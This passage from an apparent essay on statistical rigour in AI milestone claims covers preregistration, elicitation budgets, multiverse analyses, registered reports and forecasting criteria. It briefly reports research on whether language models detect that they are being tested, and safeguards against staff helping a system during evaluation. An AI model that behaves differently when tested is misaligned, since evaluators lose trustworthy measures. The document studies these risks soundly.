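| Stopping rule | The test ends after 1,000 games, whatever the score; an agent that fails to train scores zero |
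| Announcement | "Our agents mined a diamond in X% of games, with no human recordings but with rewards for 12 items along the way" |

Several of these details are easy to overlook. The game version matters because an update in 2021 changed where diamonds occur underground. The rule about chests matters because an agent can find a diamond in one without making an iron pickaxe, and people would disagree afterwards about whether that counted. Writing the announcement in advance makes it harder to leave the rewards out of the headline.

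The team must also decide how many agents to train and how many worlds to test them in. Suppose agents trained this way succeed in 8% of games on average, just short of the target, and their individual rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The variance of the measured average is then

0.04²/10 + 0.072/1,000 ≈ 0.00023.

The first term comes from having only ten agents and the second from having only 1,000 games. The 0.072 is the average variance of a single game's result for a given agent. The standard error is about 1.5 points, so the method has roughly a 10% chance of reaching the 10% target by luck. Playing ten times as many games would lower the standard error only to 1.3 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of agents. Training 20 agents and testing each in 50 worlds would lower it to 1.2 points with the same number of games, but would require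 ten more training runs.

If the agents succeeded in only four of 1,000 games, close to DreamerV3's rate in its easier version of the game, the team would have missed its registered target. It could still report that its agents sometimes find diamonds, since one sound example is enough to show that something is possible. If a problem arose that the plan did not cover, such as a software fault freezing 30 games, the team could report the success rate with and without those games.

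### Unplanned discoveries

Developers often object that they cannot plan their work because they do not yet know what will succeed. Gelman and Loken, who explained the problem of forking paths, also say that they could never have formulated the most important hypotheses in their own applied research ahead of time. Søgaard and colleagues give the example of a multilingual model study in which researchers found that knowledge transferred best between languages with similar grammar. The researchers could hardly have listed every such pattern in advance.

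This is a good argument against registering development, but a milestone claim usually rests on a final test, which a team can plan separately. The invented Minecraft plan leaves the 14 pilot runs unrestricted and fixes the rules only for what follows. Researchers who find something unexpected can report it as exploratory, then register a second test on new data. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest collecting a new test set for this purpose, or registering only the human evaluation of a finished system.

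Some discoveries don't need a second test. For example, if a system produces a correct proof while its developers are trying something else, the lack of a plan is no reason to doubt the proof.

### Sealed plans

A company may not want competitors to know which abilities it is testing or when it expects a new model. It can keep the plan private and still prove later when it wrote it. One way is to use a hash function, a public procedure that turns any document into a short string of characters. The company publishes the string on the day it finishes the plan and releases the plan itself with the results. Anyone can then repeat the calculation and check that the strings match, which they would not if even a comma had changed. Adding random text to the plan before hashing it prevents competitors from using the string to guess its contents.

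But a company could seal several plans and reveal only the one that worked. If it sealed ten, each with an independent 10% chance of succeeding by luck, the chance that at least one would succeed is 65% (1 − 0.9^10). It would be better to deposit each plan with an outside body that counts the company's submissions and publishes them all by an agreed date. McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to share its criteria with a credible third party instead of the public. A government testing institute could fill this role, since it may already receive confidential details about the model.

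### Tests that take minutes

A psychologist who registers a study before recruiting volunteers cannot easily have seen the results. An AI company can run a test in an afternoon, register the version that worked and run it again the next day, so the date on its plan doesn't prove that it had no results when it wrote the plan. Vaccaro reports that the economist John Horton and colleagues argue preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it more necessary, because cost no longer discourages repeated attempts. The template requires researchers to disclose their pilot tests, but a dishonest researcher can leave some out.

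Using new questions is a stronger safeguard. Suppose a company privately tries ten equally good harnesses on a test where chance in the choice of questions gives each score an independent standard error of 3 points. The best harness will appear about 4.6 points better than the average. If the company registers that harness and repeats the test on the same questions, much of this false gain will remain, but on new questions it will disappear on average. Trying harnesses privately then does no more harm than ordinary tuning, because any advantage that remains on the new questions is real.

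The new questions must come from a source the company cannot control. In the Minecraft plan, an outside tester draws the worlds after the agents are final. For a language model, independent examiners could write the questions after the company has sealed its plan. The tester should also count the attempts, because a company that can take a new test every week may eventually pass one by luck.

Outside evaluators can avoid the problem more simply by registering their plan before they get access to the model, when they cannot yet choose a threshold to suit its results.

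### A budget for elicitation

To find out the most a model can do, testers need to adapt their methods to it. A prompt registered months earlier may work poorly with a new model, and a low score would then reflect the prompt more than the model's ability. The International Network's guide likewise describes elicitation as an experimental process in which testers keep adjusting their methods.

Testers can keep that freedom by registering a budget instead of a prompt. They might allow themselves 200 hours of work, a fixed amount of computing and 50 versions of the harness, and say in advance how they will choose among the versions. They then freeze the chosen version and run it once on the final questions. As a starting point, the network recommends using a handful of questions for initial exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Testers should also record each change,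 the reason for it and its effect.

Reserving questions for the final score makes that score less precise. If a benchmark has 500 questions and the testers reserve 100 to 150, the standard error for a score near 50% is 4 to 5 points, compared with 2.2 for the full set. A team trying to show that a model has crossed a threshold by 3 points would need more questions.

A registered budget also makes a negative result easier to interpret. "The model failed after 200 hours of expert effort" is more useful than "the model failed" because readers can judge whether a determined user would try harder. If someone finds a dangerous ability after the budget runs out, the testers should report it as an unplanned finding and the company should act on it, since a rule against choosing flattering results doesn't justify ignoring an alarming one.

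## Multiverse analysis: reporting every defensible version of the test

A preregistered plan stops a team from choosing its test after seeing the results, but it doesn't show whether another reasonable test would have given a different answer. Researchers can find out with a multiverse analysis, in which they run every defensible specification and report all the results.

### From one dataset to 120

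Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the method by reanalysing a psychology study from 2013. That study reported that single women were less religious at fertile times of the month, while women in relationships were more religious. This pattern had a p-value of 0.012 in the first of the study's two experiments, which had 275 women.

Steegen et al. first listed the choices involved in turning the women's answers into data for analysis. They then listed reasonable options for each choice, taking them where possible from the original researchers' other papers.

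| Choice | Number of options | Two of the options |
|---|---|---|
| Which days of the cycle count as fertile | 5 | Days 7–14, or days 9–17 |
| How to estimate when the next period starts | 2 | From the length of the last cycle, or from the woman's usual length |
| Who counts as single | 3 | Women with one steady date count as single, or as in a relationship |
| What to do about irregular cycles | 3 | Keep these women, or drop them |
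| What to do about women unsure of their dates | 2 | Keep them, or drop them |

Crossing the options gives 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Steegen et al. removed 60 that were internally inconsistent and ran the original analysis on the other 120. Only seven (6%) gave a p-value below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about 5%, so they concluded that the finding was too fragile to take seriously.

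The second experiment, with 502 women, shows why reporting only the percentage of significant results is not enough. For its measure of social attitudes, 49% of 210 combinations gave a significant result. Most of the disagreement came from one ambiguous answer on the questionnaire, "dating or involved with only one partner". Nearly every combination was significant when Steegen et al. counted the women who gave this answer as single, and none was when they counted them as being in a relationship. Rewording the question would remove that choice from future studies.

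### Specification curves

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who ran the Beatles experiment, developed a closely related method in *Specification Curve* (2015). They plot the result of every specification as a dot, sorted from lowest to highest. Marks below each dot show which options produced it, so readers can see whether the low results have an option in common. According to FORRT's glossary entry *Specification Curve Analysis*, the method differs from a multiverse analysis in using this type of plot and a statistical test.

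The test checks whether chance could have produced the whole curve. Simonsohn and colleagues applied it to a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They identified 1,728 reasonable specifications, which differed, for example, in which storms they included and how they rated a name's femininity. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Most were in the predicted direction, but only 37 specifications gave significant support for the claim. If names had no effect, valid tests would still give about 43 such results on average (2.5% of 1,728).

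The specifications all use the same storms, so their results are not independent. To see what chance would produce, the researchers shuffle the names among the hurricanes to break any link between names and deaths, then rerun all 1,728 specifications. They repeat this many times and compare the real curve with the curves from the shuffled data.

An AI tester comparing two models could simulate "no effect" by randomly swapping the models' answers to each question. A claim that one model has passed a fixed threshold has no equivalent to simulate, so the plot is more useful than the test for most milestones.

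### Twenty-nine teams and one dataset

In a many-analyst study, separate teams analyse the same data, each in the way it thinks best. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. The estimated odds of a red card for darker-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times those for lighter-skinned players. Twenty teams found a significant difference and nine did not.

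This design shows what experts do, so nobody can accuse the organisers of padding the list with options no one would use. But the teams differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell which choice caused a disagreement. A multiverse analysis can identify it by changing one choice at a time and holding the others fixed.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, used a multiverse analysis to explain why two research groups reached opposite conclusions about whether larger language models are more aware of being tested. Both groups compared a model's internal activity on prompts that announce a test with its activity on ordinary prompts, then measured how well that difference separated new examples of each kind.

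Noël kept this method and changed only the wording, pairing each of six announcements of a test with each of six ordinary introductions. On four models from one family, the score rose with model size for 21 of the 36 pairings and fell for 15. Both groups' published results were within the range across these pairings. Each pairing's trend was much the same on both halves of the test items, so the differences between pairings were not just noise.

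Each of the six announcements gave both rising and falling trends, depending on which ordinary introduction Noël paired it with. A single pair of prompts therefore couldn't support a general claim about model size.

### Fairness, safety and an AI judge

Simson and colleagues (2024) used a multiverse analysis to study the fairness of a model that predicted who had public health insurance. They showed that the same trained model could get very different fairness scores depending on how they evaluated it. A company could therefore make a discriminatory model look fair without changing the model.

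Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six language models on four safety benchmarks, directly and inside three harnesses, and analysed 60,112 responses. One harness, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model answer each separately, and combines the answers. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe responses by 7.3 percentage points.

To check this result, Gringras varied the benchmarks included (three options), the models included (three) and the treatment of unreadable answers (two). In all 18 combinations, map-reduce significantly reduced the odds of a safe response, by 27% to 49%. This shows that none of those three choices explains the fall, although the results come from overlapping data and so are not independent confirmations.

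However, every specification used the same map-reduce software, which almost always dropped the answer options when it split up multiple-choice questions. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions, four of five models recovered 40–91% of what they had lost, and the fifth recovered nothing. The 18 specifications could not have revealed this because the design of the harness did not vary among them.

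Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, studied the judge in Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which one language model decides which of two others gave the better answer. Yorke kept 500 prompts and their answers fixed. GPT-4.1 judged GPT-4.1 mini against o3-mini under eight sets of instructions, one for each combination of three two-way choices. A score above 50 favours GPT-4.1 mini.

| Judging criteria | Told that the task is coding help? | Judge reasons first | Judge gives only a verdict |
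|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | No | 53.45 | 49.36 |
| Usual | Yes | 53.87 | 49.92 |
| Accuracy first | No | 52.96 | 49.48 |
| Accuracy first | Yes | 53.09 | 49.74 |

Suppose the milestone was that GPT-4.1 mini beats o3-mini. It passes in all four specifications where the judge reasons first and fails in all four where the judge gives only a verdict. The failures are by less than a point, partly because the verdict-only judge called far more ties. A fair summary would be that GPT-4.1 mini wins narrowly if the judge reasons first and roughly ties if it does not. (The verdict-only instructions under the usual criteria also left out some other steps, so the reasoning may not be the whole cause.)

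Yorke also reran each set of instructions without changing anything. With the usual instructions, the overall score moved by only about a point between runs, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Without these repeats, a researcher could have mistaken that variation for an effect of the instructions. In a smaller side test, replacing the judge with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the overall score by 0.18 points and the outcome on 38.3% of prompts. The overall score can therefore stay nearly the same across a multiverse even when the outcomes on many individual prompts change.

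### A verdict on GPT-6 Astra's twelve scores

The 12 scores that ARC Prize published for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 form a small multiverse, with one score for each combination of two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort. If the milestone is a score of 90%, the six specifications that pass are those using the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests. The verdict in this multiverse therefore depends only on the choice of harness.

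In every specification, knowing the harness is enough to predict whether Astra passes. Reporting that "Astra passes in 50% of specifications" would therefore be accurate but misleading, because it makes the outcome sound random. The percentage also depends on how many settings the testers happened to try. If ARC Prize had tested the standard harness only at maximum effort, Astra would have passed in six of seven specifications, or 86%, with no change to Astra itself.

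The average is also a poor summary of the 12 scores. Astra's mean score is 44.7% in the standard harness and 98.3% in the other, which gives an overall mean of 71.5%, but none of the scores is between 62.7% and 96.7%.

A multiverse analysis is more informative if it names the choice that decides the verdict, which here is what the harness keeps. Astra scores above 96% at every effort level if the harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and below 63% at every level if it keeps only the model's notes. Readers can then decide which condition matches the claim they care about. The margins are wide enough that luck in a single run is unlikely to have changed the verdict.

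The decisive choice depends on the threshold.

| Threshold | Passes in the standard harness | Passes in the adapter | What decides the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | Neither choice |
| 50% | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | Effort, but only in the standard harness |
| 90% | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | The harness |
| 99% | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | Both choices, and perhaps luck |

Any threshold between 63% and 96% gives the same verdict as 90%, so arguing over whether to set it at 80% or 90% would be pointless here. At a 99% threshold, the verdict would depend on a single run.

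The adapter both retains reasoning and summarises long histories, so "the harness decides" could mean that either feature, or both, made the difference. The 12 scores cannot separate their effects. To do that, testers would have to switch on each feature without the other.

### Which options belong on the list

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) warn in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* that including badly justified options can make a real effect look fragile or disappear. They recommend running all the options if there is a good reason to treat them as equivalent, and using only the best one if it is clearly better. If nobody knows whether the options are equivalent, researchers can still run the multiverse but should treat it as exploratory.

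Applying this advice to AI tests would exclude many specifications. For example, the scoring fault that gave a capable model 21.1% on MMLU is not defensible. Other specifications are sound but measure something else. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own programs. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize regards the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. These results would not belong in a multiverse comparing Astra with people under similar conditions.

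Many choices fall into the uncertain category. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026), a guide to the method, observes that researchers' choices are often defensible but seldom have a strong theoretical basis. Competent people will therefore draw up different lists of valid tests. Simonsohn and colleagues accept this and argue that publishing the whole curve still helps. If two researchers reach different conclusions, readers can tell from the curves whether they disagree about which tests are valid or have reported different results from similar lists.

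But the list of settings is also a researcher degree of freedom, because a team could add many easy settings to raise its pass rate. Gringras's study shows how much the list can matter even without that intent. In one of the harnesses, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer. In the main analysis, this harness lowered safety by 0.8 points. In a larger, exploratory specification curve that varied nine choices over five models, it significantly improved safety in 74.2% of specifications.

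Researchers can reduce this freedom by registering the list in advance, taking options from published work and inviting critics to add their own. Registration alone doesn't eliminate the freedom, because a plan can turn out to be too ambitious. Gringras planned 1,000 to 2,000 specifications but reported 18 in the main curve and 384 in the exploratory one, and disclosed the change.

A statement of which choice decides the result is also harder to manipulate than a pass rate. If a company added ten more passing settings to Astra's results, the pass rate would rise from 50% to 73%, but Astra would still fail at every effort level in the standard harness.

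A multiverse analysis does not protect against an error that all its specifications share. In a side test, Gringras used a scoring program that looked for a capital letter standing alone. When a reply began "I can determine that", the program took "I" as the answer. Fixing this error reduced the gap between two commercial agent frameworks from 48 points to 15. The specification curve had not revealed the error, which Gringras found by reading the replies.

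### Running fewer combinations

A full multiverse analysis of AI agents can be expensive. The 12 Astra runs cost about $358,500, or almost $30,000 each. Ten choices with two options apiece would give 1,024 combinations, and running each once at that price would cost about $31 million.

A fractional design runs only some of the combinations, chosen so that each option appears equally often with each of the others. Yorke's eight scores show how well this can work. Suppose Yorke had run only these four:

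| Judging criteria | Told that the task is coding help? | Judge's output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | No | Reasons first | 53.45 |
| Usual | Yes | Verdict only | 49.92 |
| Accuracy first | No | Verdict only | 49.48 |
| Accuracy first | Yes | Reasons first | 53.09 |

In the smaller design of four runs, the two verdict-only scores average 49.70 and the other two average 53.27, a difference of 3.6 points. With all eight scores, the difference is 3.7 points. The other two choices also change the score by less than half a point in the smaller design, so half the runs would have identified the same decisive choice.

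A fractional design works only if the choices have roughly separate effects. If the effect of one option depends strongly on another, the analyst can attribute an effect to the wrong choice. Such interactions are common when the models are among the options. For example, on the same questions about flattering the user, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

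Prompts can interact with models too. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tested 58 similar prompts that asked a model to rate the quality of journal articles. The prompts that worked best for Google's Gemma 3 were almost the opposite of those that worked best for a small ChatGPT model. Testers should therefore run every combination of the choices they expect to interact, and save money by running fewer combinations of the rest.

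There are other ways to reduce the number of specifications to run. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest running a random sample when the full set is too large. Bell and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, fit a statistical model to the results they already have and use it to predict the rest. They choose each new run to learn about the whole set, rather than to find the best score as someone tuning a system would.

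Testers can also start with the extreme settings. Running Astra only at maximum effort and at none, in both harnesses, would have cost about $116,700 and led to the same verdict at 90%. This shortcut is risky when scores don't steadily rise or fall with effort. Astra scored lowest at low effort, a result that testing only the two extremes would have missed.

### Ceilings, rates and learning

A safety evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should take the highest score from the multiverse and confirm it on new questions, because weak settings pull the average down. Astra's average of 71.5% is 28 points below its best score. The other results are still useful because they show how hard the best setting is to find. Almost anyone can bring out an ability that appears in every specification, but it may take some skill to bring out one that appears only with a particular harness.

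A multiverse analysis is most useful for reliability claims and adds little to possibility claims, which need only one success. A reliability claim such as "this model repairs 80% of software faults" implies that other people will get a similar rate with different prompts, harnesses and time limits, and a multiverse analysis tests this directly. The claim can be general if the rate stays near 80%, but if the rate falls to 40% without a certain tool, the claim has to mention that tool.

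A multiverse analysis can also clarify a claim about learning, although each specification then requires new training runs. The DreamerV3 team, for example, could have trained agents in Minecraft with normal and faster block breaking, each with and without the 12 milestone rewards. Training ten agents for each of the four combinations would have taken 40 runs, as many as the team made for its 2023 paper. The results would have shown whether the agents needed both kinds of help to find a diamond, or only one.

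## Registered reports: judging the plan before the outcome

A team can preregister a bad test, follow its plan exactly and still learn very little. A registered report is a paper that a journal reviews and accepts in principle before the results exist, which gives outsiders a chance to criticise the plan.

### Two rounds of review

*The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes how registered reports are reviewed in two stages. In the first stage, researchers submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, with any pilot data. Reviewers suggest changes, and if the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the finished paper whether or not the results support the hypotheses. The researchers then collect their data and submit the full paper. In the second stage, reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan and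 that the evidence supports their conclusions. Reviewers can mention a flaw they missed earlier, but the editor normally can't reject the paper for that flaw or for dull results.

Preregistration alone provides neither early criticism nor a promise to publish. Early criticism could have helped the Go-Explore team. A reviewer might have asked for sticky actions (random delays) before the team trained its networks for Montezuma's Revenge, but readers could object only after the team had announced its scores.

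The promise to publish has conditions, but they can't depend on the main result. Reviewers may ask for a check that the experiment worked, such as a comparison that should produce a known effect, and the journal can reject the paper if the check fails. In an AI test, testers could run an older model whose score they already know. This would probably have exposed the scoring fault that gave a capable model 21.1% on MMLU. Testers would run the check whatever the new model scored, so they wouldn't look for faults only after bad results.

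### Fewer confirmed hypotheses

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of registered reports in psychology and 96% of ordinary papers. It is hard to see how ordinary papers could reach 96% without some selection. Suppose that a share π of hypotheses are true, that a study detects a real effect with probability w (its statistical power), and that it finds a false effect 5% of the time. The expected share of positive results is

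πw + 0.05(1 − π).

If every hypothesis were true and every study had 80% power, 80% of results would be positive. To reach 96%, psychologists would have to be right nearly every time and run studies with at least 96% power. The 44% rate is much easier to believe. With 90% power, which some journals require for registered reports, a 44% rate would mean that about 46% of the hypotheses were true.

But the format may not explain the whole gap. Chambers and Tzavella suggest that researchers with a guaranteed publication may test riskier ideas, and that the format may attract people who were already careful. They also report that only about half of the hypotheses in registered reports come from original studies. Most of the rest presumably come from replications, and researchers often choose to replicate findings they doubt.

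The two groups of papers were also not closely matched. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, notes that Scheel and colleagues found their ordinary papers by searching for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis". O'Mahony instead paired each registered report with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, on as similar a topic as possible, and counted every hypothesis. On average, the data fully or partly supported 46% of the hypotheses in a registered report and 78% in an ordinary paper. This gap is smaller than the one Scheel and colleagues found, but still large.

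Advance review did not make hypotheses easier to find. O'Mahony judged that, on average, 69% of a paper's hypotheses were clearly identifiable in registered reports and 68% in ordinary papers, counting only papers with at least one hypothesis. A milestone test would therefore need a stricter form than the usual prose plan, with separate entries for the task, conditions, threshold and judge.

There is also some evidence that registered reports are more rigorous. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes a study by Soderberg and colleagues, in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers on 19 criteria. Half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, which partly addresses the worry that more careful researchers choose the format. Registered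 reports had the higher average on all 19 criteria. They did much better on the rigour of the methods and analysis, but the differences in novelty were small enough to be chance. The center promotes the format and some of its staff worked on the study, but they acknowledge its main weakness, the lack of random assignment to the two formats. Nosek (2022), in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, proposed a randomised trial to fix this.

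A good plan doesn't guarantee correct calculations. Chambers and Tzavella cite a check of 35 registered reports with public data and code. Other researchers could reproduce the results of only 57% of them, though the figure for ordinary papers in an earlier analysis was 31%.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

There is a parallel in medicine, although it involves registration without a promise to publish. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards had been registered in advance, and two of them (8%) found such a benefit.

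Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If neither of the two successful trials was among those twelve, 14 of the 25 teams (56%) could have reported a success by choosing their main outcome afterwards, which is almost exactly the earlier rate. Switching outcomes could therefore have produced a difference of this size, though this doesn't prove that the earlier teams switched.

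Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. Ordinary heart care had also improved, leaving new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. They found little evidence that later trials used stronger rival drugs for comparison, which might also have explained the fall, because about the same share used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%). Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000.

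### Trials in machine learning

Computer scientists have tried the format too. A 2019 workshop at ICCV, a leading computer-vision conference, invited papers based on preregistered experiments. The call for papers, ICCV's *Should We Preregister Experiments In Computer Vision?* (2019), said that reviewers were tempted to favour small benchmark improvements over other scientific merits. VisionBib's *Journals starting with prer*, an index of the field's publications, lists only seven papers from the workshop.

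A larger workshop followed at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020), in *The pre-registration experiment*, argued that researchers often leave out negative results, so other groups waste time repeating failures. They asked for papers with an experimental plan and no results, and told reviewers to judge the reasoning and the design. Authors ran their experiments after acceptance. The proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020), contain 23 finished papers. Søgaard and colleagues later wrote that the 2019 and 2021 workshops did not seem to have led to publications or changed practice.

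Albanie, Henriques and colleagues accepted ten proposals for the next round (*Pre-registration in a nutshell*, 2021). Authors submitted up to five pages by 19 September, received a decision on 22 October, and had until the following May to submit their results. Reviewers in the second stage checked whether the authors had made "a good-faith attempt" to complete the planned experiments.

The organisers' paper, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues' *The pre-registration workshop*, calls the 2020 workshop a successful pilot and reports requests to repeat it. The 23 papers show that many authors will finish a project after reviewers have accepted the plan. They can't be used to calculate a completion rate, because proceedings leave out abandoned projects. Only a count of the null findings could show whether the format made negative results more common. Authors at the workshops also ran their own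 experiments, so they could have tried an idea privately before proposing it.

### A two-stage test for milestones

An independent body could avoid that problem by running the test itself. It might work like this:

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The body | Writes down the task, conditions, threshold and judge, and the wording of the announcement for a pass and for a failure |
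| Review | Outside experts, including sceptics and rival developers | Criticise the draft; the body revises it and publishes the final protocol with the reviews |
| Entry | The developer | Submits a frozen system (the model, harness and settings) and signs away the right to withdraw |
| Run | The body | Draws new questions, runs the checks on an older model, then runs the system a set number of times |
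| Publication | The body | Publishes the score within two weeks, whatever it is |

The developer can tune without limit before entering, much as Hofman and colleagues allow unrestricted experimentation between their two registrations. After entry, the developer can comment on the result but not block it. If the older model's score is badly wrong, the body repairs the test and reruns it, even if the new system has passed.

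Publishing every entry matters because some systems will pass by luck. Suppose the threshold is 80% on 400 questions. A system with a true success rate of 78% has about a 17% chance of passing. If five companies each enter such a system, the chance that at least one will pass is about 61%. The body could cut that chance to about 14% by requiring two passes on separate sets of questions. But a system with a true rate of 82%, which is above the threshold, would then pass only 72% of the time.

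### Fast models and slow reviewers

Chambers and Tzavella regard delay as perhaps the greatest limitation of registered reports, because the first review typically takes several months. In 2026, ARC Prize tested three successive OpenAI models in about five months. If a company waited for a journal's review, the model in its plan could be obsolete before testing began.

Reviewers do not need to know which model will take the test, though, so they can finish their review before the model exists. The body could keep one protocol open for a year and accept any system during that time. Only the first entrants might have to wait for the review. The body could record the date each developer froze its system, so that slow testing would not make a milestone look later than it was. Reviews can also be quick. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Royal Society Open Science recruited reviewers who agreed to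 assess plans within 24 to 48 hours, aiming to finish the first round in a week.

If a protocol stays open, developers can train on similar tasks, as OpenAI did with the public ARC puzzles before testing o3. To limit this, the body could show some kinds of task only to reviewers with no ties to a developer. The rules may also go out of date as developers add features such as retained reasoning. Allowing any general feature that ordinary customers can use would be safer than listing the permitted settings.

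### Companies that stay away

The analogy with registered reports is weakest on incentives. A scientist gets a publication even if the hypothesis fails, but a company gets nothing comparable from a published failure, and its competitors may quote the score. Companies would probably enter only when their private tests suggested they would pass.

Letting developers choose whether or when to enter a test does less harm than letting them choose among results afterward, as long as the questions are new. A high pass rate would be a warning sign in psychology journals, but here it might only mean that developers waited until they were ready. This selection does weaken conclusions about failure, because when no system has passed, the best one might never have entered.

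The body could test publicly available models without developers' permission by paying for access. To test unreleased models, it would need outside pressure on developers. In medicine, a committee of leading journal editors had made registration a condition of publication by 2005. Governments and large customers could similarly refuse to rely on a milestone claim unless the body had tested the system. Chambers and Tzavella point out that even in medicine, registration does not ensure that anyone publishes the results, so the body should publish them itself. It should also charge its fee before the run, so that its income from an entry does not depend on the score.

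Some companies would still refuse to have their plans reviewed in advance. They could use a weaker option, results-blind review, which at least 13 journals offered by the time of Chambers and Tzavella's article. Reviewers judge the methods of a finished study without seeing its results. A company could show outside experts its test and hide the score until they had decided whether the test was fair. This would stop the experts from going easy on an exciting result, but the company could still submit only its most flattering test.

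### Access to the system

Protocol reviewers need to understand the task, but they don't need access to the model. The body running the test does need access, and few companies would hand over the weights of their best model. If the test runs on the company's own servers instead, staff could see the questions, help with the answers or substitute another model.

An observer, complete logs and a short time limit would make it harder for staff to help the system. The body could also repeat some questions later, using the version sold to customers, and look for a large drop in performance. These measures are less secure than running the system on the body's own machines, so the body should say which arrangement it used when it publishes the result. For many milestones, the remaining risk may be acceptable.

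### Claims worth the wait

A computer-checked proof does not need a registered report. A routine benchmark score for a new model does not need one either, because other people can repeat the test within days.

The case for a registered report is stronger for a reliability claim when the margin is narrow and people will act on the result, for example by letting a system handle medical records without supervision. Waiting five weeks does little harm compared with relying on a success rate that falls sharply with a different harness. If the system beats the threshold by 30 points in every reasonable specification, a multiverse analysis would settle the claim sooner.

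Claims about learning gain the most from early review, because nobody can tell from a finished agent what help it had. Reviewers would have to approve the environment, rewards and data before training, and the body judging the claim would need records of the training. This is expensive, but so is repeating a long training run. Even Søgaard and colleagues, who are wary of compulsory preregistration, suggest that perhaps it should be required for training very large language models, since few others can reproduce the work.

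Whether a safety claim should wait for review depends on whether it is reassuring or alarming. A company that wants to announce that its model cannot help someone build a weapon should have to wait for outsiders to review the test, because a weak test would give the same result even if the model could help. An evaluator who finds that the model can help should tell the company and the authorities at once, and arrange the reviewed test afterwards.

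## Settling forecasts and bets about AI milestones

Companies can decline to enter a reviewed test, but they can't stop others from writing down what would count as a milestone. Forecasters do this regularly, often years before any system comes close to meeting the criteria.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, a user posts a question, such as when an AI will first pass some test, and other users give probabilities. Each question has resolution criteria, the written rules someone later uses to settle it. The site scores forecasters by how much probability they gave to the actual outcome. Manifold runs markets in play money, where the price of a YES share serves as the probability. Two people who bet against each other need similar rules to decide who pays.

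Resolution criteria work like a preregistration written by someone other than the developer. They are public and dated, and a company can't lower the threshold after seeing its score. But their writers don't know what systems will exist at resolution or how anyone will test them, so most fix a threshold and a date and leave many of the conditions open.

| Question | Threshold and date | Attempts | Conditions | Who decides |
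|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general AI" (2020) | Four tests; open until 2200 | Not stated, apart from the word "reliably" | Limits on inputs, practice time and training data | The developer's statement can be enough; a panel of three settles disputes |
| Image bet (2022) | Three of five prompts on 1 June 2025 | Ten images per prompt | The best model, as chosen by one bettor | The bettors, or a third person if they disagree |
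| Olympiad forecast (2022) | A gold medal by 2025 | Not stated | An AI built before the exam, working within time limits | Either forecaster |

Unlike a preregistered experiment, a forecasting question usually has no one committed to running the test, so a system that could pass it may never be tested.

### Four tests for one system

Anthony (2020) opened one of the best-known questions on Metaculus, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The question was still open in late October 2025, when about 1,700 people had made forecasts and their combined estimate was 17 October 2027. The full rules, in Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), require a single unified system that can pass four tests, all easy for a typical college-educated person.

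One requirement is a Turing test, in which judges chat with a hidden partner and try to tell whether it is a person or a program. The system must "reliably" pass a test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest. The organisers never awarded that medal and last held the contest in 2019. Metaculus settled a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as "Ambiguous" in March 2025. Another, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, had closed to forecasts by December 2024 but had not yet been settled. The words "of the type" allow a substitute for the contest, but the rules don't specify how long the conversation should last, who should judge it or how often the system must succeed.

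The system must also score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as the Winogrande dataset. These are sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the solver has to work out that "it" is the trophy. The threshold is exact, but the prompt, the number of sampled answers and the scoring program are not specified. On a different test, choices like these raised Gemini Ultra's score from 83.7% to 90.04%.

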